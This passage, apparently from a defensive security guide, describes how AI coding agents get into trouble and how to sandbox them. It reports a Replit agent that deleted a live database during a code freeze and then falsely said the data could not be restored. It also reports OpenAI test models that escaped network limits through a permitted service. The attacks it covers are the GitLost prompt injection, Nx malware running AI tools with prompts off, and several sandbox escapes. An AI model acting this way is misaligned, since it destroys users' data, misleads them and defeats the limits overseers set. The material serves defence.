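These checks are decent evidence that the new version is safe and that the original storage is empty, but they can't show whether anybody copied or decrypted a file before Z.ai deleted it. Z.ai had not said whether this had happened, or released the full audit reports, when TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026) appeared on September 24. Users couldn't check themselves because they had no way to open their own archives.

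Z.ai also announced a zero data retention option. The Indian Express describes it as a feature of the coding assistant, but the Singaporean newspaper 联合早报's *卷入偷传数据风波 智谱上线中国最严格数据保护机制* says it belongs to the company's platform for using its models and that customers have to apply for it. Its exceptions are much like those in Anthropic's version. It isn't clear that the option would have stopped ZCode's uploads, because ZCode uploaded projects separately from the prompts. Z.ai addressed the uploads more directly on September 28, when it promised that nothing would go to the cloud unless the user starts it, according to IT之家's *智谱 ZCode 宣布已删除涉事云端数据，赠送用户多张重置卡和 1 亿 Token*.

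Permission prompts wouldn't have helped, because the program around the model made the upload without the model requesting it. For the same reason, a sandbox that covers only the agent's shell commands wouldn't have stopped it. The developer would have had to put the whole application in a container or virtual machine and allow connections only to the addresses it needs to reach the model. ferstar found that ZCode sent its archives straight to Alibaba's storage rather than through Z.ai's servers, so an allowlist without Alibaba's address would have blocked them. An allowlist wouldn't work if the tool's maker sent uploads and model requests to the same address. A cruder precaution is to give an unfamiliar tool a copy of the project without its history.

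### GitLost: a public issue that exposed a private repository

GitHub Agentic Workflows lets a team write plain-language instructions for an AI agent, which then runs automatically when something happens in a repository. For example, the agent can reply when somebody files an issue (a bug report or request). Strangers can usually file issues on public repositories, so the agent may read text from anyone.

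Levi's *GitLost* describes how researchers at the security company Noma exploited this in 2026. Their test workflow started when GitHub's automation assigned an issue to someone. The agent read the issue's title and text. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, and post a public comment in reply.

The researchers filed an issue that looked like a sales executive's request after a customer meeting but also contained instructions for the agent. The agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents publicly under the issue. An attacker would have needed only the ability to open an issue, not a password or programming skill.

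Noma used its own repositories for the demonstration, so no real organisation lost data, and it informed GitHub before publishing, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026). The leaked file was a README, the introductory page of a project, but the agent could read the organisation's private repositories, which could have held much more sensitive data.

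GitHub had a defence against such instructions. The model refused the request when the researchers made it on its own, but a small change in wording made it comply as if the request were part of its existing task. Behavioural limits typically have this weakness, which best-of-N jailbreaking also exploits.

Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product that no code change can fix, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. Expert Insights puts more of the blame on the configuration, because the workflow had much broader access than it needed to answer an issue. The second view is more useful to a team, because nobody can yet make a model ignore every planted instruction, but a team can give the agent a credential that reads only the public repository. A stranger could still get the agent to post an unwanted comment, but the agent would have no private data to include.

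However, such an agent can't use the company's other code to answer questions. A team that needs this could instead have a person approve each comment before it appears. But the reviewer would have to recognise private material among ordinary replies, which is harder than it sounds in a large organisation.

GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available in the autumn. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) describes read-only access as the default, with separate jobs that have their own permissions for making changes. These protections don't cover workflows that give the agent direct write permission or add custom jobs, so the safety of each workflow depends heavily on how a team sets it up. Read-only access alone also wouldn't have stopped GitLost, because the harm began with reading. A separate job that is allowed to post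 comments can post the contents of a private file unless something checks the text first.

### Nx: malware that used the developer's own AI tools

Nx is a tool for building and testing software. Developers download it several million times a week from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. On August 26, 2025, attackers published versions of Nx that contained malware. They had stolen the project's publishing token by exploiting a flaw in an automated workflow in Nx's repository. The malicious versions stayed available for several hours.

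The malware ran as soon as somebody installed the package, with all of that person's permissions. Nx's editor extension fetched the newest version automatically, so some developers got it without choosing to update. Alice's machine could have been infected when she or her agent ran `npm install` before repairing her test.

Like ordinary credential-stealing malware, it collected environment variables and login tokens for GitHub and npm. It also checked whether the machine had Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI or Amazon Q, and instructed any it found to search the disk for files likely to contain secrets, such as keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It started these tools with their permission prompts switched off. Then it uploaded the results to a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account.

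The attackers could have written their own program to search for keys. They may have used AI instead because security software recognises such a program more easily than an instruction in plain English. The security company Wiz, which analysed the stolen data, found hundreds of cases in which the AI tools had done the search, but in others the models refused.

In the first phase of the attack, the malware exposed the secrets of about 1,700 users, according to Wiz. GitHub disabled the public repositories after several hours, but by then other people had downloaded the contents. Over the next few days, attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz estimated that the attack affected 2,180 accounts and 7,200 repositories in total. Many of those repositories belonged to organisations, so one developer's infected laptop could expose the work of colleagues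 who had never installed the bad version.

A permission prompt protects the user only if the user starts the agent. Here the malware started it in the mode that skips prompts. Claude Code lets a company's administrator block that mode, which would have obstructed this method. But malware with the user's full rights can read the same files without an agent, so it's more important to keep the package away from the files.

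A developer can install packages in a container that holds the project but no SSH keys, cloud logins or wallets. Developers can also stop npm from running a package's installation scripts automatically, although some packages need them. A network allowlist would have helped less here than against ZCode, because the stolen data went to GitHub, which most developers have to allow. Tokens that expire quickly would have limited the second phase. After the attack, Nx moved to a publishing method that doesn't rely on a long-lived token.

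### Replit: a deletion without an attacker

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, spent part of July 2025 building an application with Replit's coding agent. Replit is a website for creating and hosting software, and its agent could write code, run it and change the application's live database. On the ninth day, the agent ran a command that wiped that database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,100 companies.

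Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything, and had told the agent not to proceed without his permission, but no software enforced these limits.

Afterwards, the agent's replies stated that it had "panicked" and that the database couldn't be restored. The first statement made headlines, but a model's explanation of its own action is more generated text, not a record of what caused it. The second statement was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data with Replit's rollback function. If he had believed that statement, he could have lost the data permanently.

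This incident affected one customer. Most of the public evidence comes from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. He said Replit would automatically separate the development database from the live one and was working on a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan without changing anything.

Separating the databases is the more important fix, because it works even if the model misunderstands its instructions. If an agent deletes a copy of the data, the application's users won't notice. A sandbox on Lemkin's laptop would have made no difference, because the database was on Replit's servers and the agent had permission to change it. When an agent needs live data, a credential that can read records but not delete them gives similar protection.

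Backups help recover data that an agent destroys despite the other limits, provided that it can't delete the backups too. Someone also needs to test the backups before an accident to check that they work.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

In June 2025, Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", described three conditions that are dangerous in combination, which he called the "lethal trifecta": an agent has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker could have written, and it can send information out. When a session meets all three conditions, an attacker's text can direct the agent to collect the private data and send it out.

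The idea grew out of particular flaws, including one in Copilot Chat that Willison (2024) had discussed a year before. Copilot Chat could see both private and untrusted material in the VS Code editor and could display images from the web. To load an image, a program requests a web address, and that address can carry private text to whoever owns the site. GitHub closed this route by stopping Copilot Chat from showing images from untrusted sites, but Copilot Chat still read the same private code and untrusted text.

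The four incidents match the three conditions to different degrees:

| Incident | Private data within reach | Untrusted part | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZCode | The project and its whole history | The tool's own upload feature | Alibaba's cloud storage |
| GitLost | Private repositories | A public issue | A public comment |
| Nx | Keys, tokens and other files on the machine | A package from npm | A public repository under the victim's account |
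| Replit | Business records in a live database | None | None |

In all three disclosure cases, something the user had no good reason to trust could reach private data and send it out. Only GitLost is the kind of attack Willison had in mind, in which a model reads untrusted text. In the Nx attack, the untrusted part was a program that wrote the model's instructions. ZCode is the least similar, because the tool's maker had built in the upload and the model played no part in it.

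A coding agent usually meets all three conditions as soon as it starts work. Alice's agent reads her employer's code and text that strangers wrote, and it can use the network. The untrusted content is probably the hardest to remove, because an agent that reads only its owner's text can't do much programming. It is easier to keep unrelated secrets out of the session and to restrict the network. But the Nx malware and the GitLost agent both used GitHub to publish the data they took, so an attacker who can post there can still get data out if the allowlist includes GitHub.

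Agents can also publish private material without an attacker. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports a leak that affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records. An agent can put a screenshot in the wrong repository whenever it has access to private data and a way to send it out. Filtering hostile text wouldn't prevent that mistake, but barring the agent from posting to public repositories would.

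Willison's account covers data theft but not destruction. Replit's agent deleted records without being prompted by hostile text or sending anything to an outsider. It only needed permission to delete them. An attacker who wanted to do the same damage would have to get an instruction to the agent, but wouldn't need a way to get data out. So even if a developer cut off every network connection except the one to the model, the agent could still erase every file it has permission to change.

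## Claude Code's sandbox, step by step

Claude Code originally relied on permission prompts to control what the agent did. In October 2025, Anthropic added a sandbox for the agent's shell commands.

### Why permission prompts wear out

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these prompts are probably for harmless commands such as `npm test`, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they seem to look more closely when there is something worth reading.

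Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a prepared environment without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these numbers to justify making auto mode the default, and testers with no project of their own at stake may click faster than Alice would at work. Neither point easily explains why testers caught even less after many prompts. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also report becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time.

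Many users also turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow an interpreter, such as Python or Node, which can run any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions`, the mode that skips prompts.

Even a careful reader can't always judge an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files.

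In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode's reviewing model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did, but about one in nine still got through. A sandbox limits what such a command can do once it runs.

A sandbox also reduces the number of permission prompts, because commands inside it don't need individual approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports an 84% reduction in the company's internal use. With the same reduction, if Alice normally gets 50 prompts in an afternoon, she would get eight and be more likely to read them.

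The 84% measures interruptions, not how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped. The announcement also omits the number of employees, their tasks and the settings they used. Someone whose project needs many outside services might see a smaller reduction. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that automatic approval of this kind works only if the user has configured the sandbox correctly.

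### How Claude Code builds the sandbox

As of October 2026, the sandbox is off by default. Alice can turn it on by typing `/sandbox` in a session or by changing a settings file. She can then choose between two modes. In auto-allow mode, most sandboxed commands run without a prompt. In regular permissions mode, Claude Code asks for permission as it did before, and the sandbox limits what the commands she approves can do.

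When the model outputs the command `npm test`, Claude Code runs it inside the sandbox. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, an open-source tool that gives a program a restricted view of the computer's files, processes and network. On macOS it uses Seatbelt, part of the operating system that checks a program's actions against a set of rules. The sandbox doesn't work directly on Windows, so to use it, Windows users have to run Claude Code in WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment for Windows.

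The limits also apply to every program the command starts. For example, `npm test` starts Node, which starts the test runner, which may start more programs, and all of them run under the same limits.

By default, sandboxed commands can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. Some files inside the project stay protected, including Claude Code's settings, the list of MCP servers, shell startup files and git hooks (scripts that git runs automatically, for example before a commit). If a test could change these files, it could plant a command that later runs outside the sandbox with Alice's full rights.

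For network access, Claude Code uses a *proxy*, a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs. The proxy runs on Alice's machine but outside the sandbox. On Linux, bubblewrap gives the command its own network with no connection to the outside, and on macOS, Seatbelt blocks all connections except the one to the proxy.

When `npm` needs a package, it sends the proxy a request to connect to `registry.npmjs.org`. The proxy checks this host name against an allowlist, which is empty at first, and connects only if the name is on the list or the user approves it. The proxy also looks up the numerical address behind an allowed name, and blocks the connection if the name leads only to Alice's own machine or to the internal address where cloud servers often get their credentials.

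Claude Code points programs to the proxy through environment variables. A program that ignores them can't bypass the check, because it has no other route to the internet. The same restriction also keeps some legitimate programs from connecting, including plain `ssh` and most database drivers.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs to limit both file and network access. Suppose Alice restricts which files commands can write but leaves the network open. A malicious test could then read her SSH key and send it to an attacker.

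Now suppose she restricts the network but not the files. The test can't contact the attacker, but it can add a line to `~/.bashrc`, which her shell may run whenever she opens a terminal. The next time she does, that line runs outside the sandbox, where it can read the key and send it anywhere. The test could also edit Claude Code's settings to give later commands more access.

In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic wrote that a compromised Claude Code couldn't steal the user's SSH keys. Under the default settings, only the network limit prevents this, because sandboxed commands can read the keys. If the allowlist includes any site where an attacker can receive data, a command can send the keys there. Alice can add a second barrier by making the keys unreadable to sandboxed commands.

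### A settings file and four actions

Alice could put these settings in `~/.claude/settings.json`, which applies to all of her projects:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "allowWrite": ["~/.npm"],
      "denyRead": ["~/.ssh", "~/.aws"]
    },
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["registry.npmjs.org"]
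    },
    "credentials": {
      "envVars": [
        { "name": "GITHUB_TOKEN", "mode": "deny" }
      ]
    }
  },
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(~/.ssh/**)", "Read(~/.aws/**)"]
  }
}
```

With `failIfUnavailable`, Claude Code exits if it can't start the sandbox. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false stops the model from rerunning a blocked command outside the sandbox. The `credentials` part removes Alice's GitHub token from the environment variables that sandboxed commands receive.

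Suppose the model first runs the tests. Claude Code starts `npm test` without asking for permission, and the tests can read the project and write their results there. If a test tries to change `~/.bashrc`, the operating system blocks the change. Some harmless tests will also fail. On Linux, for example, a test can't reach a database running on the laptop outside the sandbox, because `localhost` inside the sandbox refers only to the command's own private network.

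Next, the model installs a package with `npm install`. The proxy allows the connection to npm's registry, and npm puts the package in the project folder. npm also caches downloads in `~/.npm`, outside the project, so the settings file lets it write there. This weakens the sandbox slightly, because the npm commands Alice runs herself use the same folder.

Packages can run scripts during installation, and these scripts also run in the sandbox. If Alice's agent had installed the malicious version of Nx under these settings, the malware couldn't have read her SSH keys or uploaded anything to GitHub. It could have started another copy of Claude Code to search the disk, but that copy would have been in the same sandbox and unable to reach Anthropic's servers. The malware's own code could still have read other files in her home folder, such as a cryptocurrency wallet. If Alice had typed `npm install`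 in an ordinary terminal, the sandbox wouldn't have protected her.

In the third action, a script tries to print the SSH key with `cat ~/.ssh/id_ed25519`. The operating system blocks it because `~/.ssh` is under `denyRead`. The model could also try to read the key with Claude Code's built-in Read tool, which runs outside the sandbox, but the rule under `permissions` blocks that.

Alice may not need both rules. According to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, Claude Code adds every `Read` deny rule to the sandbox's list, so the permission rule should cover `cat` too. But the developer Reehals (2026) states in *Claude Code sandbox* that such a rule has no effect on a sandboxed `cat`. Anthropic's reference is newer and more authoritative, but there is no downside to writing both rules. A `denyRead` entry alone isn't enough, because it never restricts the Read tool.

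Hiding the key also keeps git from using it inside the sandbox. Alice can push the repaired code from her own terminal, or use HTTPS with a token instead of SSH.

Finally, suppose hostile text in a test file leads the model to run a command that posts the source code to `collector.example`. This address isn't on the allowlist, so the outcome depends on the permission mode:

- In manual mode, Claude Code asks Alice whether to allow the connection.
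- In auto mode, the model has to name the hosts that a command needs beyond the allowlist, and the reviewing model judges them together with the command. The proxy refuses a connection to any other unlisted host without asking.
- In `bypassPermissions` mode, the proxy lets the connection through.

People who skip prompts need the network limit most, but by default it doesn't block unlisted hosts for them. The `strictAllowlist` setting makes the proxy refuse unlisted hosts in every mode. This setting works in Alice's own settings file, but Claude Code ignores it in a repository's settings file.

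When the proxy blocks a host, the model receives the host's name and may try something else. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths when a user denies permission. By default, the model can request the same command again outside the sandbox. In manual mode, this normally brings up a new prompt, but if Alice once allowed all `curl` commands, that rule also approves a `curl` retry outside the sandbox without prompting her. Her settings file removes the option to retry outside the sandbox.

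Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. Reehals recommends starting with a short allowlist and adding a host only when a command fails without it.

### What the sandbox leaves out

With the settings above, the model could still try to send data with WebFetch, Claude Code's built-in tool for loading web pages. The sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. Anthropic lists several other parts of Claude Code that run outside it, including MCP servers on the user's machine and hooks, which are commands Claude Code runs automatically at set points, such as after an edit.

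| Part of Claude Code | Inside the sandbox? | What permission rules can do | Inside a container around the whole program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and programs they start | Yes | Allow or refuse the command before it starts | Yes |
| Tools for reading and editing files | No | Block particular files and folders | Yes |
| WebFetch | No | Allow or block particular websites | Yes |
| Local MCP servers | No | Allow or refuse calls to their tools | Yes |
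| Hooks | No | Nothing | Yes |

The Read tool runs outside the sandbox, and by default even sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer. University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* describes assuming that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads as the most common mistake. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to protect, so any file that Alice forgets to name stays readable.

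A stricter approach, which Reehals recommends, is to block the whole home folder and then reopen the project:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/", "./.env"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

This belongs in `.claude/settings.json` inside the project. In Alice's personal settings file, the dot would refer to `~/.claude`, and the project would stay blocked. Without the separate entry for `.env`, reopening the project would make the secrets in that file readable again. Programs installed in the home folder may stop working until Alice reopens their folders too. A single Claude Code setting, `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, has much the same effect.

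The allowlist has a different weakness. The proxy checks the host name but, by default, doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't distinguish a package download from an upload of stolen files. Reehals therefore warns against broad entries such as `*.github.com`, where anyone can publish. Even npm's registry accepts uploads, so malware with its own npm account could in principle publish stolen data as a package.

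The program inside the sandbox also supplies the host name, so it can give the proxy the name of an allowed site and put a different one inside the encrypted request. This technique, called domain fronting, works if both sites use the same hosting network. Anthropic suggests that users who need stronger protection run their own proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic. Claude Code can decrypt traffic with an experimental setting, but only to help insert credentials into requests, and it doesn't filter their contents.

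If bubblewrap is missing or the system isn't supported, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. It shows a warning, according to Anthropic's June 2026 documentation, but nobody is likely to see it during an overnight run, so Alice's file sets `failIfUnavailable`.

She can also test the sandbox by asking Claude to create an empty file in her home folder, which should fail. She has to ask Claude to do it, because commands she types herself at Claude Code's shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox.

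A repository can also include its own Claude Code settings. By default, these can list `excludedCommands`, which run outside the sandbox but still go through the usual permission checks. A company can make Claude Code ignore these entries by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false in the settings it manages for employees. Alice can do the same by passing that setting when she starts Claude Code, but having it in her personal settings file isn't enough.

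### Putting the whole program behind a boundary

Permission rules work well for the built-in tools. For example, Alice can stop the Read tool from opening `.env` or limit WebFetch to a few websites. But the rules can't control what an MCP server does after a call starts, and they don't apply to hooks. To restrict MCP servers and hooks, she has to put Claude Code itself inside the boundary.

One way is the sandbox runtime, a separate Anthropic package that was still in beta in November 2026. It starts Claude Code inside the same kind of bubblewrap or Seatbelt sandbox, so the same limits apply to the file tools, MCP servers and hooks. By default, the runtime blocks the network and almost all file writes, so Alice has to allow what Claude Code needs, including access to its configuration folder and the connection to the model.

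Allowing writes to the configuration folder could let a hostile session add a hook there. The hook would run with Alice's full rights the next time she started Claude Code without the runtime. The runtime protects some configuration files automatically, and Anthropic advises users to block writes to the rest.

Alice can also run Claude Code in a dev container, which is a Docker container with the project folder attached. Anthropic publishes an example with a firewall that blocks every address the user hasn't approved. The container holds no SSH keys unless Alice puts them there, so she doesn't have to remember every secret on her laptop. A virtual machine separates the agent from the laptop even more strongly.

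Anthropic considers the sandbox for shell commands insufficient for unsupervised runs, even in auto mode. It tells anyone who skips all permission prompts to use the runtime, a container or a virtual machine.

In all of these setups, the agent can normally still change or delete the project's files, so Alice needs a backup. The project's git history may not be enough, because most of it is stored in the same folder.

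### How other coding agents compare

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compares the source code of eleven agents, most of them coding tools. In July 2026, five had no built-in sandbox, and a sixth, Hermes, had none when it ran commands directly on the user's machine.

| Agent | Built-in isolation for commands, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Codex | Bubblewrap on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS, processes with reduced rights on Windows |
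| Gemini CLI | The same three methods, or Docker and other containers on Linux |
| Claude Code | Bubblewrap or Seatbelt, if the user turns it on |
| OpenHands | Docker and other containers, or a remote machine |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | Docker, Singularity or bubblewrap, depending on the setup |
| Hermes | None on the user's machine; can use a container or a remote machine |
| Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Aider, Pi, OpenClaw | None |

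Barbaste and colleagues consider Codex's sandbox, which is on by default, the most serious investment of the eleven. According to OpenAI, Codex normally starts in `workspace-write` mode, in which commands can change files in the workspace but can't use the network. Codex asks for approval before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network.

Codex would therefore handle Alice's four actions differently. The tests would run. Installing a package would need her approval or a change in the settings, since installs fail while network access is off, according to course slides from UT Austin. Codex would block the command that posts source code to an unknown address unless she approved it.

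Codex could probably read the SSH key, because its default mode limits writing much more than reading. Users can block particular files with a permission profile, so Alice would have to list the files containing her secrets for Codex too.

Codex also makes `.git` read-only inside the workspace, along with `.agents` and `.codex`, which hold files that configure the agent. Claude Code protects only parts of `.git`, such as the hooks, so the model can commit from inside the sandbox. In Codex, a commit should need approval because it writes to `.git`. This is more cautious, but it adds a prompt to something developers do many times a day.

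Codex can also have a second model review its approval requests, much like Claude Code's auto mode. OpenAI says this changes only the reviewer, not the sandbox's limits.

Some of the agents without a sandbox rely on permission rules. OpenCode, for example, parses each shell command before running it, which can catch commands that reach outside the project, but by default it allows most actions inside it. Size doesn't explain the difference between the agents, since Hermes and OpenCode are both large programs.

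Pi's developers left out a sandbox on purpose, arguing in their security documentation that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". The University of Vermont's warning shows that people do misunderstand Claude Code's sandbox this way. Still, the risk of misunderstanding seems a better reason to explain a sandbox's limits clearly than to have no sandbox. Pi's users can add a sandbox through an extension, but until they do, a hostile test can write to `~/.bashrc` and contact any address on the internet.

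## Four boundary failures of 2026 and their repairs

Four failures in 2026 show where the limits around an agent tend to break. Researchers demonstrated three of them in their own tests and told the vendors before publishing. The fourth happened at OpenAI, whose test models went on to attack a real company.

### Cursor: an approved command in altered surroundings

If the user turns on auto-run mode with an allowlist, Cursor's agent can run commands without asking. According to Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, such lists rest on the assumption that anything dangerous will trigger a prompt the developer can refuse.

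On January 14, *The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026) showed that this was false. Lisichkin works at the security company Pillar Security. Cursor ran several commands built into the shell without approval, even when the allowlist was empty. These commands could change environment variables, which affect how many developer tools behave. Hostile text in a web page or document could therefore get the agent to change these variables first, so that a command Alice had approved would run the attacker's code. Some variants of the attack didn't need an approved command.

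The attacker's code ran with the user's rights, so it could reach SSH keys and everything else in the user's account. Security researchers had described the trick in 2020, but at that time an attacker needed access to the victim's machine. An agent that follows planted instructions provides that access. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no known attacks when the flaw became public, according to the flaw's entry in MITRE's public catalogue, *CVE-2026-22708* (2026).

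Pillar had reported the flaw in August 2025. Cursor called it a "systemic issue" in September and released a fix in January 2026. *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists version 2.3 as the fixed release. Cursor now asks for approval whenever its checker can't classify a command. It also warns that the allowlist is "best-effort" and that people may find ways around it.

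The fix closes this route but adds more prompts, which users mostly approve. Lisichkin would rather drop command allowlists and run the agent's commands in isolation. Dropping them seems to go too far, because an allowlist can still catch an honest mistake, though it is a poor defence against an attacker.

It is safer to limit what a process can reach, because a sandbox's limits still hold when a changed environment makes an approved command do something unexpected.

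### Pillar's July findings: files that outside programs trust

Six months later, on July 20, *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) showed that isolation can fail as well. It presented seven ways around the protections of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity.

In four of the seven cases, an agent that could write only inside the project folder could still affect the rest of the computer, because a program outside the sandbox ran something the agent had written there. Developers tend to assume this can't happen, but code editors routinely run things from the project when they look for its Python installation, read git's data, or start tasks described in its settings. These helper programs had the user's full rights, so the agent's files could put the whole account at risk, including cloud logins and the right to publish packages, without the agent leaving the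 sandbox.

The resulting rule is to protect configuration files, hooks and build scripts in the workspace. Claude Code and Codex already protect some of these files, but two of the Cursor findings show how easily a list of protected files can miss something. In one, Cursor ran hooks from `.claude`, a folder that belongs to Claude Code. In the other, Cursor identified git's data by its location, but git can also keep that data in a folder that isn't called `.git`.

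Cohen and colleagues therefore also recommend that the product ask for approval when the agent creates or changes anything that runs automatically outside the sandbox and, where possible, run the helper programs under the same limits as the agent. The second measure is probably stronger because it also covers files that nobody thought to list.

Build scripts and tests are harder to protect because the agent often has a good reason to edit them. If Alice's agent fixes a test inside the sandbox and she then runs `npm test` in her own terminal, the agent's code runs with her full permissions. She can read the changes first, or run the tests in a sandbox or container.

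A stranger can also write such a file before the agent starts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three flaws of this kind in Claude Code, reported between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the simplest case, a downloaded project's Claude Code settings contained a hook, which Claude Code ran on startup before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait to read the project's settings until the user has agreed to trust the folder.

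Pillar's other three findings had different causes:

- Codex allowed a command because its name suggested that it only reads, though it can do more with certain options. This is close to Cursor's January mistake.
- On macOS, Antigravity's sandbox allowed everything except a list of dangerous operations, and the list was incomplete.
- Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI left the agent able to contact Docker, a program for running containers, on the same machine. Docker could do things that the sandbox forbade the agent. Products should block access to such local services unless the task needs them.

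Pillar lists five of the seven as fixed, including all those in Cursor and Codex. OpenAI rated the flaw in Codex's list of safe commands as high severity and paid a reward for it. Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but downgraded them because it considered the flaws difficult to exploit, and Pillar lists no fix for either. In one case, Google reasoned that an attacker would have to trick the user or get them to trust a repository containing planted instructions. This is easier than it sounds, because developers open strangers' repositories all the time.

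Pillar sells software that monitors how other programs use an agent's files, so it benefits if customers believe a sandbox isn't enough. Still, the vendors' own patches support most of the findings.

### Claude Cowork: a whole disk behind one folder

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work, such as turning a folder of contracts into a list of renewal dates. When it worked locally on a Mac, it ran commands in a Linux virtual machine, and the user chose which folder to connect. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that the virtual machine could access this folder and the `.claude` folder but nothing else on the Mac.

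On July 23, researchers at Accomplish AI reported that the virtual machine had read and write access to the Mac's whole disk. Ordinary sessions couldn't see the disk because only the virtual machine's administrator account had access, according to The Hacker News. But a recently disclosed Linux flaw let the agent gain administrator rights. The agent could then read and change any file that the Mac's user could, including SSH keys and cloud logins, without a permission prompt.

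Accomplish AI said about 500,000 people running local sessions on macOS were affected. The researchers, who named the flaw SharedRoot, had tested it on their own Mac, and SOCRadar's *SharedRoot* (2026) found no confirmed attacks. This is less reassuring than usual, because security software on the Mac can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI argues that updating Linux won't solve the problem for long, because similar flaws appear regularly and a virtual machine is always likely to lack the latest fix. For a more lasting fix, the researchers advise sharing only the folders the user has connected, or at least making the shared disk read-only. SOCRadar also considers the broad sharing the most consequential part of the design. Sharing only the connected folders is much better, because a read-only disk would stop the agent from changing files but not from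 reading the SSH keys.

Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no fix. In March, it had rejected a separate report about Cowork on Windows because the attacker would already need to be running code on the user's computer, according to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026). That reasoning wouldn't apply to Accomplish AI's finding, because the attack starts from code inside the virtual machine, which Cowork used to limit the harm such code could do.

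News reports on the flaw noted that Cowork now ran in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem. Android Authority's *Claude Cowork lands on web and mobile to handle the office work* (2026) dates that change to July 7, 16 days before the flaw became public. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* presents the change as a convenience that lets work continue after the user closes the laptop, and doesn't mention security. It's therefore unclear whether Anthropic meant it as a repair, though it does protect people who use the cloud from the flaw. Anyone who still ran Cowork locally in July remained exposed.

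Since October 6, new Cowork tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans have run only in the cloud, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*. Tasks already started on a user's computer stay there until the user finishes them. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says local sessions also remain available for existing desktop installations, which matters mainly to companies.

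A cloud session can reach only the connected folders, and only while the desktop app is open, but Anthropic's servers process every file the agent opens. A local session also sent the provider whatever the model read, though a script in the virtual machine could presumably process a large spreadsheet without sending most of it anywhere. People who chose local sessions for that reason now depend more on Anthropic's terms.

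Anthropic refers users to Claude Code if they want to keep new tasks on their own computer. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so unless they turn it on, they will have less isolation than Cowork's virtual machine was supposed to provide.

### What a permitted service can reach

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July had no direct internet access, but they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in a service they were allowed to use for software packages (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI has reported the flaw to the vendor.

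An allowlist entry can give access to whatever the permitted service can reach, although the assumption here was that it gave access to that service alone. A service that downloads packages has to reach the internet, so anyone who takes control of it can too. If Alice's company runs its own package server, she should check what that server can connect to before she adds it to her allowlist. A server that can contact only npm's registry would be much less useful to an attacker.

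Data can also leak through a permitted service that has no flaw. Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's API, so its allowlist has to include that address. An outside researcher reported that hidden instructions in a file could get Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network check allowed the upload because the address was approved.

Anthropic now describes each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning permission to do everything the address makes possible. It fixed the failure with a proxy that passes requests to the API only if they carry the session's token. Cowork can still reach the address, but an upload to somebody else's account fails.

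### Whether these cases count against sandboxes

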